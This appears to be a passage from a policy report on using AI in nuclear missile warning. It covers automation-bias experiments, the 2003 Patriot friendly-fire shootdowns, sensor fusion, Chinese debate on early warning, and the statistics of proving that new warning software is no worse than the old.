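Two studies with military participants found less blind trust. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then heard from an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

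On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but they can't prove it.

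Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and testing is normally a good reason to trust a system. But they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description was no guide to whether a particular answer was correct. A crew that knows its new software has outperformed the old might likewise trust it more, even on an event where it fails.

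Both groups also rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the count appears to include people who kept an answer that was already right. Distrust can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

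The other military study found that distrust of AI was the larger effect. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes experiments he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross on a replica of a real targeting aid. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

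An officer who distrusts every AI recommendation, though, will reject good ones along with bad ones. In missile warning, that could mean reporting a real attack late.

Medicine has better data on what happens when the advice is bad. Stein reviews a large randomised study in which accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, AI help would improve average accuracy only if clinicians had the accurate version in more than about 72 to 80 percent of cases. When clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's reasoning, the biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the improvement over 11.3 points was not statistically significant. More information may therefore make people more willing to use an AI, as in the Israeli study, without making them much better at spotting its errors.

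### How far these people resemble a warning crew

None of these participants was on a real missile warning shift. In the Petrov-like experiment, 68 percent had no relevant expertise and only 9 percent had any military connection. They also played the leader, whereas a crew reports an event and leaves the decision about retaliation to others. Crews train for their task and can telephone a radar site, so they may well be better at resisting bad advice. In Stein's review, experts were generally less prone to automation bias than novices, though not immune.

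But a real crew may have watched its software succeed for months or years, rather than in the survey's four practice crises. The crew would also be under much more stress than a survey creates, and the software might draw on thousands of signals, too many for anyone to review in time. Teamwork isn't a reliable protection either. In experiments that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

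Asking officers what they would do is a weak substitute for testing them. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that their trust in AI depended on its precision, human control and outside oversight, which is evidence against the idea that officers want to defer to machines. But Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, and then shut one down for that reason in a simulator.

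The experiments therefore show that over-reliance is possible and varies a lot with training and experience, but they don't give a failure rate for the crew's branch of the event tree. The figure of one half is invented to illustrate the consequences of severe over-reliance, and nobody has measured the actual rate in a real crew.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American air defence crews made this kind of mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* describes how one battery destroyed a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, after mistaking it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Both crew members died. SpaceNews reported that a battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and that a Patriot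 missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 the following week. The F/A-18's pilot was killed.

The psychologist John Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the incidents, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes (Hawley 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The error rate is much lower as a share of all flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, which would mean one shootdown per 20,500 sorties. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery, but the comparison shows how a system can classify nearly all aircraft correctly and still make a mistake in almost one in five engagements.

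Several safeguards failed before the Tornado was shot down. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause and that the equipment identifying the aircraft as friendly had failed. According to Brookings, the battery's communications suite was still in transit. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

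After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed within days. Radar interference created a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries below were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The procedure included a human check, but the director did not know, or had forgotten, how the automation would respond to the order.

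Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army encouraged crews to react quickly and trust it "without question". It then used less experienced crews and shortened their training, even though automation had made the system harder to supervise. Hawley concluded that the equipment and crew together were not reliable enough at identifying aircraft.

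Patriot used conventional automation, not a learned model, so these failures count against legacy systems too. The comparison with missile warning is limited because a Patriot crew has seconds to stop a shot, while a warning crew sends a report that other people can still question. The incidents are good evidence that an organisation can turn a human check into a formality, but not of how often a warning crew would make the same mistake.

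The Air Force overcorrected after the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed them from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission.

### When two sensors become one

Software can also make the second type of sensor a weaker safeguard, because dual phenomenology relies on the two types failing independently. If a single model combines infrared and radar data into one verdict, a strong enough false signal from the satellite may outweigh the lack of a radar detection.

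This can happen even when the combined model is more accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose an infrared sensor and a radar each score signals like the invented detector in the first section (0 on average for background, 5 for missiles), with independent noise. One rule reports a missile only if both scores exceed 2.5. A fused rule adds the scores and reports a missile if the total exceeds 6.8. Suppose an unusual glint of sunlight then gives an infrared score of 8, while the radar picks up only ordinary background.

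| | Both scores must exceed 2.5 | Total must exceed 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles missed | 1.2 percent | 1.2 percent |
| False alarms per million ordinary background signals | 39 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the glint causes a false alarm | 0.6 percent | 88 percent |

On ordinary signals, the fused rule raises about one-fiftieth as many false alarms without missing more missiles. Adding the scores is mathematically the best possible rule under these assumptions about noise, but it fails on the glint because the glint breaks those assumptions. If such glints made up more than about 43 of every million background signals, the fused rule would raise more false alarms overall. It would still look far better on a test set without glints.

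A learned model could do better than simple addition if its training data included many glints. It could still fail on a kind of error missing from that data, and a fault in the shared software could corrupt both sensors' reports at once. If 1 in 100 of the false threats that reach the second type of sensor in the event tree came from a shared fault which that sensor could not stop, the total risk would roughly double. If 1 in 10 did, the risk would rise elevenfold.

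Fusion is still useful because it can locate a missile more precisely, reduce the effect of noise and keep working when one sensor fails. A government could use a fused model for tracking and still require separate infrared and radar reports, from separate software, before telling a leader that an attack is under way. In the table's terms, the government would accept more ordinary false alarms, which crews can sort out, in return for protection against a rare false alarm that looks completely convincing. Similarly, reactor regulators calculate accident probabilities but still insist on layers of safety systems that are unlikely to fail together, as Saltini and Pan note.

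### The Chinese debate

China's radars and infrared satellites would allow it to practise dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom (2026) think it probably does not require this before a nuclear launch. They wrote *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, drawing on Chinese military journals and textbooks. Several studies by authors with military ties propose combining data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into one judgement about whether an object is a ballistic missile. A commander who receives only that judgement may not be able to tell what each sensor detected.

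Chinese experts worry about false alarms. In 2021 an expert in the military's newspaper cited the American and Soviet false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. In 2024 the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo argued that putting nuclear forces on higher alert makes false alarms more likely. But the specific remedies Richter and Tom found are mostly technical, such as better ways to filter infrared signals. They suspect the military prefers these to procedural checks, which would slow its response. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

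This evidence is indirect. China keeps its launch procedures secret, and engineers who write about fusion have little reason to discuss what a commander must confirm before a launch. Richter and Tom say that a confident judgement is difficult. They would change their minds if, for example, China gave fused results only an advisory role, or used separate algorithms for each type of sensor. The same question applies to American plans, since officers want FORGE to match radar data with satellite data.

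### What happens to the time saved

Faster software could make the crew's check better or shorter. If it saved three minutes of a missile's half-hour flight, the crew could use them to contact a radar site, or commanders could demand the report three minutes earlier. Messmer hopes that AI will give leaders more time but fears that operators won't have enough time or information to challenge it.

Military targeting gives some reason to expect that armed forces will use the time to do more. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI that could generate 50 a day, and worries that armies will strike many more targets as a result. This argument is theoretical. Sources also disagree about how long people spend checking such targets. Messmer cites reports that Israeli operators had too little time to verify the output of Lavender, a targeting system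 used in Gaza, while Kahn and colleagues think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

Warning crews can't create more launches to fill their time, but commanders could lower the detection threshold until false tracks filled that time again. They may also value speed for its own sake. Richter and Tom write that a research director in China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. The American rule that lets site commanders drop the second release action in a crisis also favours speed.

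The time saved is therefore more likely to be used for checking when a rule reserves it for that purpose. For instance, a government could forbid any attack assessment until the radars have had a chance to detect the missile, even if the software reports high confidence. The rule would delay the assessment of a real attack, and a country that planned to launch on warning might not accept it.

### Using AI as a second check

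The same AI can make the system safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it checks threats before or after the crew does. Suppose it can recognise 80 percent of false threats. If it screens them first, and the crew then relaxes and lets half of the remainder through, the risk in the event tree rises tenfold. If the crew judges each threat first and the AI then catches 80 percent of the crew's mistakes, the risk falls to a fifth of its original level, fifty times lower than in the first arrangement.

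This assumes that the AI catches the crew's mistakes as often as it catches other false threats. Human and machine errors on images overlap little, which gives some hope that it would, but a model that learned from the crew's own decisions might repeat their mistakes. Stein recommends that a qualified person make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output, at least for the findings that matter most to safety. Regulators reviewing a reactor have time for this, but a missile crew may not. The AI should also flag a disagreement instead of cancelling the crew's report, because cancelling it could block a true warning.

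Screening out false tracks before they reach the crew can still be worthwhile, because no crew can study thousands of them carefully. It might also improve the crew's judgement, because real missiles would make up a larger share of the remaining tracks and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. But a quieter screen could make it harder to stay alert. The general who asked for Hawley's study described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

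Hawley thinks that people who insisted on approving every step would be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once, so he does not conclude that armies should avoid automation. He wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to question it. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reported that as of 2017 similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

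## What it would take to prove either standard has been met

To prove that a system meets a fixed limit, testers have to show that its true error rate is below that limit. For the relative standard, they only have to show that the new system errs no more often than the old one, which they can sometimes do without knowing either system's error rate. The relative standard is therefore much easier to prove when errors are common, but when errors are extremely rare, operating experience can't prove that a system meets either standard.

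### Why waiting can't prove a very low rate

By the rule of three, a warning system would have to run for about 30 million years without an accidental launch before anyone could be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. If all nine nuclear-armed states used identical systems and pooled their records, they would still need more than 3 million years. A single accidental launch would increase the record needed to about 47 million system-years.

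Engineers had this problem long before machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one program they examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. Extrapolating that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

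Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for software that rarely receives an input but that testers can run quickly. Suppose attack-assessment software faces one false threat a year and can judge a simulated one in a tenth of a second. Testers could then run 30 million simulated threats in five weeks. But this would only show how the software handles the kinds of threat the simulator's designers thought of, and it would leave out the crew and the president.

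A claim to meet the ceiling must therefore rely on a model of the parts, such as the event tree. In the invented example, three safeguards each let through 1 false threat in 100, and the leader acts on 1 in 10 of those that pass all three. Testers could support these figures with 300 error-free trials of each safeguard and 30 of the leader (if a leader could be tested), for a total of 930 trials instead of 30 million.

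The saving in trials depends on each safeguard working just as well against threats that have already fooled the others. Checking this directly again takes many trials. Showing that the first two safeguards together let through fewer than 1 threat in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, and adding the third takes 3 million. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a shared weakness made them fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run both programs for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

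Repeated trials of a single program may not be independent either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a nuclear plant's protection system to show that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". For example, if the trials were independent, 3,650 launches without a miss would put the miss rate below about 0.08 percent. But if the launches were of only 50 kinds, and the software always detected or always missed a given kind, they would count as only 50 trials, and the limit would be about 6 percent.

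### Comparing two programs on the same data

The relative standard is easiest to test when the old and new software process the same sensor data. Suppose both analyse 1,000 launches that radars have confirmed, with these invented results:

| | New software detects | New software misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old software detects | 930 | 8 |
| Old software misses | 22 | 40 |

Of the same 1,000 launches, the old software misses 62 and the new software misses 48. They disagree on 30 launches, of which the new software detects 22 and the old software detects 8. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results like these, uses only the disagreements, because the other launches don't help to decide which program is better. If the programs were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance that 8 or fewer of the 30 would favour the old software would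 be 0.8 percent. This is good evidence that the new software misses fewer launches. If the testers had used a different set of 1,000 launches for each program and found the same totals, the chance of a gap at least this large in the new software's favour would have been about 9 percent, which is much weaker evidence.

Pairing also reduces the work of finding out what really happened. Testers have to investigate only the 30 disagreements, and they don't need to know about the 40 launches that both programs missed, which are the hardest to find. To test the new software against a fixed limit, they would need to know about those 40 as well. If they didn't, the software would appear to miss 8 launches in 960, or 0.8 percent, when its true miss rate was 4.8 percent.

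The testers would also need a table of false alarms, since the new software could have produced the first result just by using a lower threshold.

A successful comparison says little about the absolute risk unless someone knows the old system's error rate. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can safely claim before testing the new system. If the old system fails with known probability p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, then:

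highest expected failure probability = 1 − (1 − p) × c

If the old system fails 0.1 percent of the time and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the formula gives a failure rate of 1.1 percent for the new system, eleven times the old rate. The figure is this high because the calculation includes a 1 percent chance that the new system always fails. Even a few successful tests would rule that out, so the formula is very cautious. Still, when the old system rarely fails, "almost certainly no worse" is a much weaker claim than it sounds.

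### How much worse is acceptable

A buyer might accept a slightly higher miss rate in return for far fewer false alarms. A non-inferiority test checks that the new software is not worse than the old by more than a stated margin. Testers work out the largest difference that fits the data, and the software passes if this is smaller than the margin. If the two programs have missed equally many launches, the largest difference at 95 percent confidence is approximately:

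1.645 × √(share of launches on which they disagree / number of launches)

If, out of 1,000 launches, each program misses 15 that the other detects, the formula gives 0.9 percentage points. The new software therefore passes if the margin is 1 point but fails if it is 0.5. With the same share of disagreements, the software would need about 3,250 launches to pass at 0.5 points, or 11 months of data at ten launches a day. At 0.1 points, it would need about 81,000 launches, or 22 years of data.

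*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises drug regulators' guidelines for choosing the margin. Researchers should use the narrower of two limits. The first typically preserves at least half the established drug's effect, and the second is the smallest difference that matters clinically. The first would be useless for missile warning, because if the old software detects 99 percent of launches, a replacement that detects only 49.5 percent would still preserve half its effect. The margin would have to come from a judgement about how many extra misses commanders can accept, and nobody appears to have published such a judgement.

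Testers also have a reason to choose a wide margin, because it makes the trial smaller. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found relative margins above 1.5 in trials that compared heart stents or valves from different manufacturers. The review also warns against accepting worse results in return for a benefit that exists only in theory. Studies have found that dissolving stents, for instance, may not provide the benefits their designers expected, such as fewer late blood clots. A buyer who accepts more missed launches in return for a clearer screen should likewise have evidence that crews make better decisions with it.

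An easy test can also make poor software look acceptable. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to tell a good treatment from a bad one will tend to find no difference, which counts as a pass in a non-inferiority test. A test set of bright, isolated rocket plumes would have this effect. Testers could check for it by including a deliberately weakened copy of the old software, because the test is too easy if that copy passes.

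Even when each test is well run, small losses in performance can add up over a series of upgrades unless testers compare every version with the same original. Medical researchers call this problem "biocreep". *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin (how much worse a new drug may be) partly on the trials that first showed the older drug worked. For missile warning, this would mean keeping a working copy of the original software and its test data.

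### From hours to millions of years

Whether a comparison is practical depends mainly on how often the error happens. Suppose testers know the old yearly rate a exactly and want to confirm that the new rate is b. They accept a 5 percent chance of approving software that is no better, and want an 80 percent chance of recognising a real improvement. The number of years they need is approximately:

1.55 / (√a − √b)²

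The time needed to confirm a halving is 18 years divided by the old number of errors per year. The table uses the Space Force's count of 6,500 potential events a month for false tracks. The other error rates are invented, and the two rows on missed launches assume ten launches a day.

| Error | Number a year with the old software | Time to confirm a halving |
|---|---|---|
| False tracks | 78,000 | 2 hours |
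| Missed routine launches, if 1 in 100 | 36.5 | 6 months |
| Missed routine launches, if 1 in 1,000 | 3.65 | 5 years |
| Serious false alarms | 1 | 18 years |
| Mistaken launches | 0.00001 | 1.8 million years |

A two-hour test would be too short, because hundreds of false tracks might come from the same bank of cloud. A test over several days would be more convincing, though it would still cover only one season's sunlight. But false tracks are so common that testers could confirm even a 10 percent reduction in about three days.

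The square-root formula slightly understates the test time for serious false alarms. An exact calculation gives 19.4 years, but it assumes the old system's rate is known exactly, which in practice it isn't. Running both systems side by side to measure both rates would take about 36 years if their false alarms were unrelated. A paired test would take about 13 years in the best case, where the old system also produced every false alarm that the new one did. With yearly upgrades, the Space Force would replace FORGE's software many times before any of these tests ended.

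Neither standard can be tested directly for mistaken launches. A government has to rely on a model whether it claims that its new system has made accidental nuclear war less likely or that the system meets a fixed limit.

### Running old and new side by side

American missile warning has used parallel running at least once, in the 2016 trial of the Block 10 ground software. According to DOT&E's *SBIRS High*, testers had also collected data from January to May, before the main test. At ten launches a day, the 80-day main test would have provided 800 launches. If the two systems disagreed on 3 percent of them, this would be enough for a margin of about 1 percentage point, but not 0.5. The results are classified, so it isn't publicly known whether anyone made a paired comparison.

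Other trial periods have led to vaguer claims about relative performance. After the 2012 trial, DOT&E's *SBIRS* reported that adding the new satellite "did not degrade overall mission performance", a non-inferiority claim with no published margin. In 2024 the Space Force tried out the FORGE framework on real events at a centre that analyses infrared data for intelligence and battlefield awareness. SatNews' *SSC achieves operational acceptance of OPIR Battlespace Awareness Center OBAC on FORGE* (2024) reports that it performed "in family with the legacy system", which suggests a comparison but gives no error rates. Satellite Evolution reports that Space Operations Command accepted an update to the older SBIRS software, which the 2nd Space Warning Squadron uses, after a trial period, but it doesn't mention a side-by-side test.

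Space Systems Command's announcement that FORGE was accepted for missile warning in 2025 doesn't describe a side-by-side test either. Such a test should have been possible, because FORGE can process data from the existing SBIRS satellites.

Running the old and new software in parallel can reveal which launches only one detects, which false tracks only one produces, and how quickly each responds. But if the crew sees only the old software's output, the trial can't show whether people would rely too heavily on the new software. Testers would need a separate trial in which crews used the new software, preferably with some errors deliberately added to its output.

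The bigger limitation is that peacetime and regional launches differ from those in a large nuclear attack. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of easy launches and 10 percent of hard ones, such as those it must detect through jamming. If 1 launch in 100 is hard in peacetime, the detector misses about 0.2 percent overall. If half the launches in an attack are hard, the same detector misses about 5 percent.

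*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows that evidence from one setting gives a cautious estimate for another if the first has a larger share of hard cases and each kind of case is equally difficult in both. Peacetime evidence fails this condition because it has too few hard launches. A test set in which 80 percent of launches were hard would give a miss rate of about 8 percent, above the 5 percent expected in the attack. Testers could build such a set from recordings and simulations, but they would have to guess correctly which launches an attack would make hard to detect.

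### Combining the standards

Neither standard can be tested at every level, so a government could use both. Saltini and Pan combine the goal that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear use with a numerical ceiling and layers of safeguards. But they don't suggest choosing the test according to how common the error is, or keeping the old software as a separate check. The combination that follows is an inference from their proposal and the statistics above.

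For false tracks and routine missed launches, the government would require a paired comparison with a fixed original version. For accidental launch, it would calculate the risk with an event tree and compare it with the ceiling. Since even the four-step example was uncertain by a factor of about nine each way, a cautious regulator might require the calculated risk to be no more than a tenth of the ceiling. That margin would still not account for any shared failure missing from the event tree.

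Keeping the old software running would provide some protection that doesn't depend on the model. Salako and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which engineers add an independent safety monitor that can act on its own. The enlarged system then fails to act only when both parts fail, so it should miss no more dangerous events than the old system. Salako and colleagues allow for a small chance that the monitor causes trouble.

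In missile warning, this arrangement reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If either program could trigger a report, together they would miss 40 of the 1,000 launches in the earlier table, compared with 62 for the old software alone, but the crew would receive the false alarms of both. If both had to agree, they would miss 70, but no false report could go out unless the old software had also made the mistake. The new software couldn't make false reports more frequent, however badly it performed, and engineers could confirm this from the design without waiting 18 years for statistics.

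A reasonable compromise would be to let either program alert the crew but require both to agree before the system reports a large attack to national leaders. The extra misses would matter less there, because hundreds of missiles would give both programs many chances to detect the attack. The main danger is that jamming or damage could disable the old software and delay a true warning, so the crew would need a way to report an attack without it. Allowing that would weaken the guarantee, especially if the crew trusted the new software too much.

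The Space Force has recently kept an old system running alongside its replacement in a related field, tracking objects in space. DOT&E reports that the service accepted the new software, Atlas, in September 2025 after a trial period, but was not yet ready to retire the older system, which it had once planned to shut down by 2022. It kept the older system because Atlas still lacked some necessary functions, not because it wanted a permanent check on Atlas.

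A permanent check would be harder to maintain in missile warning because the satellites are changing too. The old software can process data from the SBIRS satellites, but those will eventually be retired. Engineers could adapt the software's rules to the new sensors, but the adapted version would be a different program, and testers would have to measure its error rates again.
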